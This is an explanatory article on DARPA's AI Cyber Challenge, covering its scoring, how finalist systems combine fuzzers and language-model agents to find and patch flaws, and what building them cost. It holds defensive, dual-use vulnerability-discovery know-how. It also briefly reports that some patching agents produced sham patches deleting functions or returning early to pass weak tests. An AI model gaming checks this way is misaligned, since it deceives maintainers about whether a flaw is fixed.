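# The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and what it costs to build autonomous systems that find and patch vulnerabilities

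## What the competition asked of its systems

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition in which teams of security experts built software that finds and repairs flaws in other people's software without human help. Specialists call such a program a cyber reasoning system (CRS), and they call a flaw that an attacker could use a vulnerability. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, launched the competition in August 2023 and announced the winner in August 2025. Under DARPA's official rules, the *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the ban on human help was strict, and teams lost access to their own cloud accounts the moment the scored round opened.

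The cost of building and running these systems matters beyond the competition because software that finds vulnerabilities for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The build cost is the people, time and money that go into creating a system. The run cost is the bill for using a finished one, which covers rented computers and fees for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The unit cost is the run cost divided by the number of results, and it depends heavily on which kind of result is counted. Suppose a $10,000 run produces 50 crashes from 20 distinct vulnerabilities, and the system properly repairs 5 of those vulnerabilities. The unit cost is then $200 per crash, $500 per vulnerability or $2,000 per proper repair. Different people may pay the build and run costs, because the finalists had to publish their code and anyone who downloads it starts from work that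 somebody else has already paid for.

### From launch to results

DARPA announced the competition on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The aim, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023), was to secure the code that runs the internet and critical infrastructure. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to supply models and expertise. DARPA funding was available to up to seven small businesses, and all other teams entered without it. DARPA (2023) planned for at most 20 semifinalists and five finalists.

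In *SoK*, the main analysis of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 42 teams at the August 2024 semifinal. Trail of Bits (2024), a New York security company that took part, counted 39, and DARPA (2024) reported receiving "nearly 40" systems, so a few teams probably never submitted one. The organisers tested the systems on altered versions of five well-known programs, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. Seven teams reached the final. Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse came from industry; Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain came from universities; and Team Atlanta had members from both.

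After three unscored practice rounds in the spring of 2025, the scored round opened on 26 June and ran for about 143 hours. The organisers made its 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. They hid 63 vulnerabilities in the challenges, most of them written by hand and modelled on old, known flaws, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. A system could also score with a zero-day, a real flaw that the software's maintainers did not yet know about. Each team could spend up to $135,000, with $85,000 for Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 for language models, and submissions made after either budget ran out did not count. On 8 August 2025, DARPA announced Team Atlanta as the winner, with Trail of Bits second and Theori third (*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

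DARPA ran a similar competition, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. More than 100 teams entered, and seven systems competed in the final on 4 August 2016, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Those systems worked on binaries, which are compiled programs, without the source code. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes as purpose-built. The systems also attacked one another, which required working exploits. In AIxCC, each system worked alone on the source code of real C and Java projects. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, describes the change as a move from laboratory demonstrations to deployable tools. Shellphish, the team that placed third in 2016, was a finalist again in 2025.

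### The vocabulary, with an invented example

Suppose a photo library stores captions. The first byte of each record gives the length of the caption, and this C function copies the caption into a space of 64 bytes:

```c
void read_caption(const uint8_t *record) {
    char caption[64];
    uint8_t n = record[0];           /* length, as the file gives it */
    memcpy(caption, record + 1, n);  /* nothing checks that n <= 64 */
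    show(caption, n);
}
```

One byte can hold any number up to 255, so a file can give the length as 200. The function then writes 136 bytes past the end of the space, an error called a buffer overflow.

Fuzzing finds such errors by running the program on altered files, often millions of times. The fuzzer starts with a few ordinary files, changes some bytes, and keeps the variants that reach new parts of the code so it can alter them again. It cannot easily click through a whole photo application, so a programmer writes a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes straight to `read_caption`. An overflow does not always crash the program, because the stray bytes may land somewhere harmless. The programmer therefore builds a sanitizer into the test version of the software, which checks each memory access and stops the program with an error report at the first byte out of bounds.

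The file with 200 in its first byte is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that reliably triggers the crash through a given harness. To turn it into an exploit, an attacker would still have to choose overflowing bytes that made the program do something useful to him, such as run his commands, and get past any protections on the machine. The competition awarded no points for exploits.

A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw. Here, adding `if (n > sizeof caption) return;` before the copy would be enough. Removing captions from the library would also stop the crash, so the organisers ran each project's functional tests on the patched version to check that its features still worked. The rules also banned sham repairs. Their example is a program that releases the same memory twice and is "fixed" by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

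The remaining two terms, SARIF report and bundle, concern paperwork that takes up maintainers' time. Some tools look for flaws by reading code without running it, and many of their warnings are false. SARIF is a standard file format for these tools' warnings. In this example, a SARIF report might give a file name, a line number and the label "buffer overflow", and the system would have to judge whether the warning was correct. The organisers sent out 13 of these reports in the final, 8 valid and 5 invalid. A bundle links the PoV, the patch and the SARIF report for the same vulnerability, so that a maintainer receives them together.

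### Full scans, delta scans and supplied harnesses

In a full scan, the system received a whole codebase and could look anywhere in it. In a delta scan, it received a codebase and one change to it, and DARPA counted only flaws that the change had introduced or exposed, even if the faulty line itself was old. For example, a developer might cut the caption space from 256 bytes to 64 to save memory. The copying instruction was harmless before, because a one-byte length cannot exceed 255, but the change makes it dangerous.

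Of the 48 scored challenges, 32 were delta scans, with a limit of six hours each, and 16 were full scans, with a limit of twelve hours each. The changes that contained planted vulnerabilities were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, which is far less to search than a codebase of several hundred thousand lines. Two thirds of the challenges therefore came with a strong hint about where to look, but they contained only about half of the planted vulnerabilities (30, compared with 33 in full scans).

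Every scored challenge also came with harnesses and with scripts for building the software with sanitizers. The organisers took these from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, and added projects to it where necessary. Five further challenges had no harness, but they were unscored and optional. Costs from the final's scored round therefore exclude the work of writing harnesses and getting a project to build with a sanitizer, which somebody has to do first for software outside OSS-Fuzz.

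The rules defined a vulnerability as a flaw that allows a crash reachable through a harness. Sanitizers for Java broaden this definition somewhat, since they can also report other behavior, such as an input making a program open a file outside its permitted folder. But a login page that accepts an empty password without triggering a crash or a sanitizer report would have earned no points, even though the flaw is serious.

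### The scoring

| Submission | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 1 to 2 | The crash can be reproduced |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | It stops all known crashes from at least one vulnerability and passes the functional tests |
| SARIF assessment | 0.5 to 1 | The verdict on the report is right |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | The linked items belong together |

The semifinal counted only PoVs and patches, as programme manager Andrew Carney showed in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. A system could score for patching a flaw only after proving the flaw itself, which penalised systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The final dropped that requirement but set a harder test for patches, which had to withstand every PoV that any team or the organisers had produced for the vulnerability.

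The ranges for the first three rows come from time decay. Full points went to an instant submission and half to one at the deadline, with a straight line between:

time factor = 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

The clock for a SARIF assessment started when the report arrived. A correct bundle earned half the combined points of its PoV and patch, plus a bonus for including the right SARIF report. The bonus was 1 point with a PoV alone, 2 with a patch alone, and 3 with both. A bundle could therefore earn at most 4 + 3 = 7 points. A wrong link made the bundle's value negative. Zhang and colleagues give the worst case as −7, but the rules set the SARIF bonus to zero when a link is wrong. Read literally, that limits the loss to 4 points.

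The sum for each challenge was then multiplied by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of accurate submissions among those that counted as either accurate or inaccurate. At r = 0.9 the loss is a hundredth of one per cent. At r = 0.5 it is 6.25 per cent, and at r = 0.4 about 13 per cent. Only below that does it really bite: a system that was right one time in five lost 41 per cent. Kim and colleagues write that false submissions "significantly degrade" the score, which is hard to square with a formula that let a system be wrong half the time for a sixteenth of its points.

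Sending a second proof of vulnerability (PoV) for the same vulnerability did not lower a system's accuracy factor, but only the last PoV scored, so the delay reduced its points. A patch that built correctly but failed the functional tests did not lower accuracy either, because programmers in ordinary work try, fail a test and try again. A patch did count as inaccurate if it fixed nothing or if a later patch replaced it.

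Here is one score worked by hand, for a delta scan with a six-hour limit:

- The system submits a PoV after 1.5 hours. The time factor is 0.5 + 4.5/12 = 0.875, so the PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points.
- It submits a working patch after 3 hours, for 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.
- A SARIF report arrives after 2 hours, with 4 hours left, and the system judges it correctly an hour later. That earns 0.5 + 3/8 = 0.875 points.
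- It links all three correctly. The bundle earns (1.75 + 4.5)/2 + 3 = 6.125 points.

The total is 13.25. If the system also sent three patches that fixed nothing and one PoV that did not reproduce, four of its eight submissions would be accurate, so the factor would be 0.9375 and the final score would be 12.42.

The patch and the bundle account for most of those points because the scoring was designed to reward whatever saves maintainers the most effort. An attacker would have no use for a patch, an assessment of a warning or a bundle. He would want the PoV from this run, worth 1.75 of the 13.25 points, so a team's ranking is a poor guide to how dangerous its system would be if an attacker used it.

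### Who wrote the record

Much of what is publicly known about the final comes from a paper by Zhang and colleagues, which first appeared in February 2026. It is a "systematization of knowledge" (SoK), a type of survey common in computer security. Several of the people who wrote it belonged to Team Atlanta, the winner, and others to Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse. Six work for Kudu Dynamics, the contractor that organised the competition. Taesoo Kim, who directed the study, is also the first author of the winning team's technical report. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), DARPA's partner in running the competition, funded the work, and Team Atlanta also contributed a gift.

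Insiders had sources that nobody else had: the official database of scores and logs, the code of all seven systems, and conversations with every team. At least two security experts read each codebase. When the code contradicted a team's own account, they relied on the code. They also asked all seven teams to check the description of their techniques, but only three confirmed it.

The scores and spending totals come from the competition's own database and leave little room for partiality, though even basic counts have changed. DARPA first reported 70 planted vulnerabilities and later corrected the number to 63, so some 2025 documents, including the winning team's report, give percentages based on the old total. The paper's explanations call for more caution. When it attributes a rival's low score to a crashed server rather than a weak design, competitors are making that judgement from logs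 that each team uploaded selectively.

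## The source code: what the teams had to build

Much of the code in each system has little to do with security. Each team's server had to accept tasks over the network from the organisers' server, work on several at once and send back results, and nobody could restart it by hand. lkmidas (2025) recalls in a blog recap that a system had to stay up for as long as ten days in the final, although the scored tasks took about six. Kim and colleagues name four requirements behind the winning system, Atlantis, none of which is about finding flaws. It had to handle many challenges at once, survive the failure of any one of them, make full use of the budget, and follow the organisers' rules on logging and deployment.

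Atlantis starts a separate manager program for each challenge, so that a crash in one does not stop the rest. The manager builds the project, divides computers and model credit among the modules, and replays every PoV before submitting it. In a delta scan, it also replays the PoV on the old version of the code to rule out crashes that predate the change. Each fuzzer needs its own build of the program, so the module for C software supports seven ways of compiling the same code, and for some of them it bypasses the official OSS-Fuzz scripts. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FuzzingBrain team, which came fourth, wrote its own software for routing requests to language models because ready-made software kept failing under load.

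The other five systems are Buttercup (built by Trail of Bits), RoboDuck (Theori), Artiphishell (Shellphish), BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) and Lacrosse, which shares its team's name. All seven follow roughly the same steps, and one of the planted flaws illustrates what each step has to do.

### A flaw hidden behind an encoding

Apache Commons Compress is a Java library that unpacks archives such as zip files. It writes each file to a folder the user has chosen, under the name stored in the archive. Two dots in a file path mean "one folder up", so a file named `../notes.txt` would land outside the chosen folder, where it might overwrite something important. This is called a path traversal, or a "zip slip" when it happens in an archive. The library rejects such names.

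For one delta scan, the challenge's author, Tim Allison, added a step that decodes URL encoding in the path, but only after the library has checked the path. URL encoding, used in web addresses, replaces a character with a percent sign and a two-character code (`%2e` stands for a dot). A name with encoded dots therefore passes the check and is decoded into a dangerous one just before the library writes the file. According to AIxCC's *movie*, the organisers' page on this challenge, the flaw is easy to detect and fix, but a PoV takes some effort. Five teams scored with a PoV and five with a patch.

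The organisers planted harder versions of this flaw in the same library. AIxCC's *Forget Midnight* describes one that depends on knowing which obscure Unicode characters turn into dots or slashes when a program standardises its text. Another, in AIxCC's *Pedestrian Fisherman*, uses symbolic links, files that point to other places on the disk.

### Finding flaws by fuzzing

A fuzzer that began with random bytes would need a very long time to produce anything the library accepts as an archive. Five of the seven teams therefore collected sample files before the competition, from OSS-Fuzz, GitHub and similar places. Their systems then had to choose which samples suited an unfamiliar harness, which was harder than downloading them. RoboDuck ranks samples by how much code they reach, while Artiphishell and BugBuster compare the harness's name and likely input format with the samples they have.

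Every system except FuzzingBrain also uses a language model to generate starting inputs for the fuzzer. The model reads the harness, infers what kind of data the harness takes, and generates examples. When the fuzzer gets stuck, Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell prompt a model again for an input that gets past the obstacle.

Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell go further and have the model describe the input format itself. Atlantis's model writes this description in a custom notation called Testlang. For the photo captions in the earlier example, the description would define a record as a one-byte length followed by that many bytes of text. The fuzzer can then lengthen a caption and correct the length byte to match, or deliberately set the length to an extreme value. If a format is too intricate for the notation, for example because it involves checksums or nested compression,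 the model attaches a small Python program that produces valid data. Atlantis checks the description for errors, test-runs the Python, and tells the model which lines of the target the resulting inputs reached, so that it can revise. Artiphishell's counterpart is called Grammar Guy. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison based on interviews held before anyone had released code, put Grammar Guy's cost at a sizeable part of Shellphish's budget for language models.

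All seven systems run many fuzzers in parallel, and all but FuzzingBrain copy useful inputs from one to another. Atlantis, Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse add other C fuzzers to the standard one because, as Kim and colleagues explain, an engine that does badly on one harness may do well on another. Their C module runs three engines side by side, and a separate component merges the inputs, discards the redundant ones and returns the rest to all three.

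The teams that built Atlantis, Artiphishell and BugBuster, all of which included university researchers, also altered the engines themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that Atlantis and BugBuster use directed fuzzing, which steers mutation towards chosen lines of code. In Artiphishell, a model annotates the program so that the fuzzer can detect progress even when an input reaches no new code. Only Atlantis uses concolic execution, which follows one run of the program, records each branch condition as an equation, and solves the equations to find an input that would have taken the other branch. For this, Team Atlanta adapted an existing tool for C and wrote a new one for Java.

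At the opposite extreme, FuzzingBrain uses plain libFuzzer, the standard engine, for C. It keeps the shared folder of inputs from overflowing by deleting everything older than ten minutes.

Random mutation is unlikely to produce the encoded path, however many fuzzing engines run. Sample archives get a fuzzer as far as the unpacking code, but it must then put a percent sign and the right two characters into a file name without corrupting the archive. Coverage offers little guidance, because the program runs much the same lines whether those two characters are right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues list this flaw among those whose conditions a fuzzer's feedback does not help it meet.

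### Finding flaws with a language model

A language model can start from the code instead. Atlantis, RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain, Artiphishell and Lacrosse first list suspect places. The list comes from the model's own reading, conventional tools that search code for known bad patterns, and inventories of "sinks". Sinks are instructions that do harm if an attacker controls their data, such as those that open a file or run a command. According to Trail of Bits, Theori got thousands of candidates from a tool named Infer.

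Most candidates are false alarms, so the systems need a filter. RoboDuck has a model classify each candidate and uses the probability the model assigned to its answer as a measure of confidence. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an explanation. Lacrosse takes a weighted vote among several models, and Artiphishell takes one among models and tools. FuzzingBrain first finds which functions a harness can reach and then has models rank them. For Java, Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a filter that leaves a few hundred sinks and keeps more than 96 per cent of the exploitable ones. In a delta scan, the change itself does much of the filtering. In Commons Compress, for example, the change adds the decoding step between a security check and an instruction that writes a file.

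The next task is to write an input that triggers the flaw. Five systems give this task to an agent, a language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop. Buttercup's agent does this without a list of candidates. Lacrosse has a list but no such agent, and uses its candidates only for patches. BugBuster has neither and relies on its fuzzers.

In FuzzingBrain's basic strategy for delta scans, Sheng and colleagues give the model the code change, the harness and advice on the kinds of error that the sanitizer can detect. The model must answer with a Python script that writes a file called `x.bin`. The system runs the script and feeds the file to the harness. If nothing crashes, it sends back the harness's output and a summary of which functions and branches the file reached, and asks for another attempt. After five failures it switches to the next model on a list of five, so one strategy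 can go through 25 scripts. In a more advanced strategy, the system asks for five files at a time, adds the full text of every changed function, and repeats the request for particular classes of weakness, ten for C and fifteen, including path traversal, for Java.

The script may look like a detour, since the harness needs only the file. Suppose the model has to overflow the caption from the earlier example. It could write out 201 bytes one by one and hope to count correctly, or it could write this:

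```python
data = bytes([200]) + b"A" * 200
```

When a model writes a Python script to generate a fuzzer input, it can leave the counting to Python and use the standard library to compress data, compute checksums and assemble a valid archive. Models do all of these unreliably by hand. Kim and colleagues add that a script is a readable record of the model's reasoning, so after a failure the model can correct the faulty line and keep the rest. Zhang and colleagues write in their main text that every team that used models for fuzzer inputs chose scripts, but their detailed comparison lists Lacrosse as asking for raw bytes. The other six teams used scripts somewhere in their systems.

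Atlantis's report describes an example from a practice round, again in Commons Compress, where the organisers had hidden a back door that opened only if a compressed file carried one exact timestamp. Atlantis's record of a failed attempt marks the conditions that the input met on the way to the flaw. Only the timestamp test and the dangerous line behind it are unmarked. The report's solution script gives the timestamp as an ordinary decimal number, which Python converts to the right four bytes. Atlantis allows up to four such rounds of correction. It also requests two other kinds of script, one that generates randomly varied inputs and one that modifies existing inputs, in case no single attempt succeeds.

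Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell split the job between two agents. One looks for any input that reaches the suspect line, and the other turns that input into one that triggers the flaw. All five systems with a PoV-writing agent pass the agent's inputs to fuzzers, including those that fail, because an input that nearly works may need only a small mutation to trigger the flaw. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also send information from the fuzzers to the agents.

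For the encoded path, a model that reads the change can detect that the library will decode the name after checking it. It can then write a script that builds an ordinary archive and gives one file an encoded name. The fuzzer failed because it lacked a piece of general knowledge about web addresses that the model has from its training.

### Patching

All seven patching systems run the same loop. Each diagnoses the cause, generates a patch and validates it, then repeats the process if the patch fails. It then removes duplicates and submits the rest.

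Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell treat diagnosis as a separate step, because a program often crashes in a different place from the mistake that caused it. In Commons Compress, the sanitizer reports an error when the library accesses a file outside the permitted folder, but the mistake happens earlier, when the code checks the file's name before decoding it. The proper fix is to decode the name first. Three of the four systems compare several PoVs for the same flaw at this stage, since their common features help identify the cause. Artiphishell also ranks possible causes statistically, without a language model.

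To generate a patch, every system gives a model the crash report and lets it search the project's code. Most systems also index the code, and some add a debugger or advice for each class of weakness. Two teams trained their own models, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. Its system, Atlantis, includes a version of Meta's open model Llama that the team trained to choose which pieces of code to fetch.

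To validate a patch, the systems compile the patched program, replay the PoV and, except for BugBuster, run the project's own tests. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Atlantis's patching component, calls a patch that passes these checks "plausible", since it may still be wrong. For example, a patch that rejected every file name containing a percent sign would stop the attack on Commons Compress and might well pass the tests, but it would also reject a legitimate file called `50% off.txt`. Several systems therefore add more checks. Artiphishell fuzzes the patched program for five minutes to see whether the crash comes back in another form, and three systems ask a model whether the patch addresses the real cause.

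Atlantis runs eight patching agents, six of its own and two existing open-source ones, Aider and SWE-agent. It accepts the first patch that passes validation, which removes the need for a judge but gives faster agents an advantage. During development, the team noticed that some agents quickly produced patches that just deleted a function or returned early from it, and that these patches passed when a project had few tests. The team therefore set a fixed order, with the more trustworthy agents first. They also had agents that run at the same time use different model suppliers, so that one supplier's rate limit couldn't stall them all.

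Teams lose points for duplicate patches. Fuzzers may report the same flaw dozens of times with slightly different crashes, and crash reports alone do not reliably show which crashes have the same cause. When Atlantis has a patch ready, it replays all waiting crashes on the repaired program and groups those that no longer occur, since they probably had the same cause. Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster also look for the smallest set of patches that covers every known PoV. Artiphishell waits at least an hour before submitting in case it finds a better set, while the others submit at once.

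RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also write patches for flaws that they have not managed to prove. This suits cases like Commons Compress, where the repair is easier than the proof, but the system has no crash to test the patch against. All three limit the number of these patches and submit them late. RoboDuck waits at least 45 minutes and checks how well its proven patches have done, FuzzingBrain waits until half the time has passed, and Lacrosse submits half an hour before the deadline. FuzzingBrain fuzzes the patched program as a substitute for a PoV, for 60 seconds according to Sheng and colleagues, or 25 according to Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the submitted code.

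### Judging warnings and linking results

The teams built much less to handle SARIF reports. Atlantis and Buttercup call a warning correct if it matches a PoV they already have and otherwise do not answer, so they cannot reject a false one. Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse ask a model to judge whether the warning is correct or incorrect. FuzzingBrain looks for a matching PoV and, if it finds none, has three models vote, but it submits only verdicts of "correct". RoboDuck compares the warning with its list of suspect code, calls it incorrect if nothing matches, and changes its answer if evidence appears later.

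Bundles need hardly any dedicated code. When a system writes a patch in response to a PoV, the two are already linked, and all seven systems submit such pairs. BugBuster and Lacrosse never add a SARIF report to a bundle.

### Seven ways to divide the work

Atlantis and Artiphishell are the broadest systems. Team Atlanta's rule was to include any technique that found something the others missed, so Atlantis has several independent bug-finding modules as well as its eight patching agents. Artiphishell has 53 components, and Shellphish built its own platform to start them on demand and pass data between them. Building systems this broad takes many people, and both came from large research groups.

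Buttercup reflects the opposite judgement, that if experts divide a problem well enough, the model only has to handle small questions. Its workflows are fixed in advance. Four patching agents work in sequence, one each to find the cause, plan the repair, write the code and review failures. To find bugs, Buttercup uses two standard fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java, with test cases from a model (Trail of Bits, 2025). The company avoided the most expensive reasoning models on principle. Kim and colleagues report that it used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

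RoboDuck leaves more decisions to the model than any other system. Theori wrote its own software library for agents, and each agent decides which code to read and which tools to call. The whole system works from a central list of suspect code. Agents try to prove that the entries are vulnerable, patch them and match warnings against them. According to Trail of Bits' comparison, the agents follow the working habits of human reverse engineers, which keeps them on task, so the system also relies on expert knowledge.

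FuzzingBrain relies on models almost as heavily but has a much plainer structure. Its 23 strategies, 10 for PoVs and 13 for patches, are separate Python scripts that run side by side on about 100 rented machines, and many of them are variations on the same conversation with a model. AI wrote over 90 per cent of the system's code, but Sheng and colleagues still had to build two tools for tracing which functions call which, one for C and C++ and one for Java, because the tools they tried were slow or wrong on real projects. They also report that the fuzzers and models both run from the start, whereas Trail of Bits had understood from the interviews that the fuzzers started only when the models had failed.

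BugBuster prioritizes fuzzing and uses models to generate starting inputs, write patches and judge warnings. Its builders simplified several ideas from academic papers because they preferred stable tools. To produce varied patches, its single patching agent uses 16 combinations of settings for the model's randomness and the background information it receives.

Lacrosse also relies on fuzzing. Its task distributor is written in Lisp, one of the oldest programming languages still in use. The team reused and modernised a system nearly ten years old. To write patches, Lacrosse tries cheap models first and uses expensive ones if those fail.

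### What people wrote in advance and what they left to the model

| Part | Written by people beforehand | Left to the model during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | Sample collections and rules for matching them to harnesses | New inputs and descriptions of formats |
| Fuzzing | Engines, sanitizer settings, exchange of inputs | Help when the fuzzer gets stuck |
| Listing suspect code | Inventories of sinks, search patterns, reachability tools | Ranking and dismissal of false alarms |
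| Triggering input | The loop of running, measuring and retrying | The format, the conditions and the script |
| Patch | Compiling, replaying, testing, removing duplicates | Most of the diagnosis and the new code |
| SARIF and bundles | Matching rules and limits on submissions | Verdicts where no PoV exists |
| Running the service | All of it | Nothing |

The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table, because much of the model's input is expert advice in plain English. FuzzingBrain's prompts explain what each class of weakness looks like, and one of its patching strategies retrieves example repairs from a catalogue. Atlantis marks the important lines in code before showing the code to the model. An expert can write this kind of knowledge down with little effort, and a stronger model may not need it.

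The other kind of expertise is harder to replace. A fuzzer build that fails on one unusual project, a sanitizer that the system failed to enable, or a rule that treats two flaws as one can each cause the system to miss a vulnerability it could otherwise find. Preventing such mistakes takes an expert who knows the tools and checks each case. Zhang and colleagues note that no team tried to give this work to a language model. In 2025, models had replaced some of the expertise needed to read code, guess formats and write repairs, but very little of the expertise needed to keep the tools working on unfamiliar software.

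Someone who wanted only to find flaws could also build far less, because a system can produce PoVs without the parts that handle patching, SARIF verdicts and bundles.

### Which parts earned the points

The source code can't show which of these parts were worth their cost, because a component may be in the code without ever having contributed a point. Comparing scores can't isolate the effect of a single technique either, because the seven systems differ in so many ways. Researchers usually answer this kind of question with an ablation, in which they remove one component, run the system again and see how much worse it does, but nobody has done this across the seven systems.

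Without such an experiment, Atlantis's logs only partly show what each technique contributed. They record 118 PoVs that passed the organisers' automatic check, including duplicates. The module that handles both C and Java, which had the largest allowance for language models, produced 84 of them. The specialised C module produced 18 and the Java module 15, and one could not be assigned because the logs were damaged. But the leading module contains ordinary fuzzing, directed fuzzing, concolic execution and several model-driven generators, which all feed one pool of inputs, so a PoV may come from a file that a model wrote and a fuzzer then altered twice. Each PoV is also attributed to the module that found it first, and the logs do not show whether another would have found the same flaw an hour later.

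One comparison casts doubt on the value of directed fuzzing, an elaborate component that only Atlantis and BugBuster had. In delta scans, neither found a flaw that all the systems without directed fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning, more than directed fuzzing, explains why the systems did well when a code change indicated where to look. That inference from the final's results is reasonable but modest, since the two systems also differ from the rest in many other ways.

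A proper test would require moving the techniques onto one platform and running them with equal resources. Zhang and colleagues judged this too expensive for their study because of the model fees and the labour needed to take apart seven large systems written in different styles. OSS-CRS, a Georgia Tech project, has since started building such a platform.

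## Team accounts: people, time and outside money

The finalists have described at length how they built their systems, but they haven't said in their papers, talks or interviews what the labour cost. The nearest thing to a total comes from Trail of Bits, which wrote after the final that the seven systems together took "thousands of hours" to create. That must be far too low, because Trail of Bits alone credits about nine people with its final system, and nine people working full time work more than 10,000 hours in eight months. A better estimate has to start from how many people worked on each system, for how long and at what wage.

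### Who the builders were

The technical report on Atlantis by Kim and colleagues has 46 authors, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Team Atlanta split into separate groups for C, Java, multi-language bug finding, patching and SARIF reports, and the groups chose different designs so that a failure in one would not disable the others. The later paper on the patching component, *PATCHISLAND*, has 14 authors, all of whom are among the 46. The FuzzingBrain paper by Sheng and colleagues has eight authors, six at Texas A&M University, one at City University of Hong Kong and one at Imperial College London.

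FuzzingBrain had about a sixth as many named people as Atlantis, but it earned 39 per cent as many points and finished fourth. It also beat Shellphish, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a large research team, like Team Atlanta. They count FuzzingBrain among the smallest teams and credit its result to a focused strategy and heavy use of AI to write the code. In *A Conversation with Michael Brown About Designing AI Systems*, Brown, who led the Trail of Bits team, recalls that Team Atlanta followed much the same design principles as his own team but had more people and therefore built more components.

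An author list is a poor measure of a team's headcount. It counts a supervisor who read drafts the same as a student who wrote code every day for two years, and it may omit people who left. For example, the security firm Zellic helped start Team Atlanta but dropped out in early 2024 to seek DARPA's small-business funding, according to the team's account after the semifinal.

The slides for Trail of Bits' conference talk *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) are better evidence because they give each person's role. They list 14 people, five of them for the semifinal only. The other nine include leads for bug discovery, input generation, orchestration, patching and code analysis, and two people who wrote practice challenges for the system. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* describes the entire company as 10 engineers, which fits the size of the team in the final year but can't be right for a firm that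 put 14 people on one project.

For the other teams the record is much thinner. Dashes in the table mark the gaps.

| Team | People | Background | Known period of work | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 46 authors | University laboratories and Samsung; winners of hacking contests | October 2023 to June 2025 | "Purely focused" on the competition; no percentage |
| Trail of Bits | 14 named, about 9 in the final year | Security research firm | December 2023 to June 2025 | "Nonstop" before the semifinal; no percentage |
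| Theori | – | Security firm; winners of hacking contests | August 2024 to June 2025 for the final system | – |
| FuzzingBrain | 8 authors | University researchers | – | – |
| Shellphish | – (a "large" team) | University researchers; third in 2016 | – | – |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | – | University researchers | About two years | One core member set aside coursework and research |
| Lacrosse | – | Research company with an older system | – | – |

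Many of these people had built such systems before. Tyler Nighswander of Theori was on the team that won the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, as he explained in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025). His colleagues also play capture the flag, where hackers break into deliberately flawed software, and have won the best-known contest, at the DEF CON conference, eight times. Several members of Team Atlanta had worked on bug finding for another 2016 entrant, Crspy. Lacrosse's builders came from the company SIFT, and Zhang and colleagues trace the system's fuzzing to work that SIFT researchers published in 2013 and 2016. At least four of the seven finalists, including Shellphish, therefore brought people or software from the previous generation of cyber reasoning systems.

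The top two teams also both drew on Georgia Tech. Every member of Team Atlanta has some connection to the university, according to its *All In for AI Cyber Challenge Finals in Las Vegas*. Brown took his doctorate there too, and he mentions another Georgia Tech PhD on his team in *Buttercup's Hybrid Approach* (2026), an interview by the Open Source Security Foundation. A newcomer with the same budget but without these contacts might have struggled to hire comparable people, a difficulty that wage costs don't reflect.

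### Two years of work, or eleven months

Team Atlanta started preparing in October 2023, about 21 months before the scored round. Trail of Bits applied in December 2023, according to its project timeline. The company describes "working nonstop" from March 2024, when DARPA awarded it funding, until it submitted its semifinal system in mid-July (Trail of Bits, 2024).

Much of the first year's work never reached the final. Trail of Bits calls its second version of Buttercup "essentially a from-scratch rebuild". Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) reports that the company's semifinal system came first among all the entries, but Theori still wrote its final system between August 2024 and June 2025, according to its README. If we count only the systems that ran in the final, development took about 11 months.

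Team Atlanta spent some of its earlier time preparing for requirements that later changed. Before DARPA settled the rules, the team expected to support more than ten programming languages and to score points by reading code, so it invested in static analysis and in training its own models. It returned to fuzzing when the organisers announced that teams had to produce a crashing input. The team also worked on classifying flaws by type, but the organisers then asked instead for the code change that had introduced each flaw, and the final required neither. Before the semifinal, the team spent most of its engineering effort on the Linux kernel. As far as the team could tell, no team's system worked properly on the kernel in the semifinal. The final's 24 projects did not include the kernel.

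Language models also improved during the competition. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, says in OpenSSF's *From Skeptics to Believers* (2026) that his team tested every available model service at the start and found none usable. Its motto was to leave them alone and show what traditional tools could do. Around the semifinal, newer models began to interpret code even when the team had deliberately scrambled the names in it, and the team then put a lot of effort into designing agents. Someone starting in late 2024 could have skipped the early skepticism, although the teams also learned in the first year which traditional tools were worth keeping.

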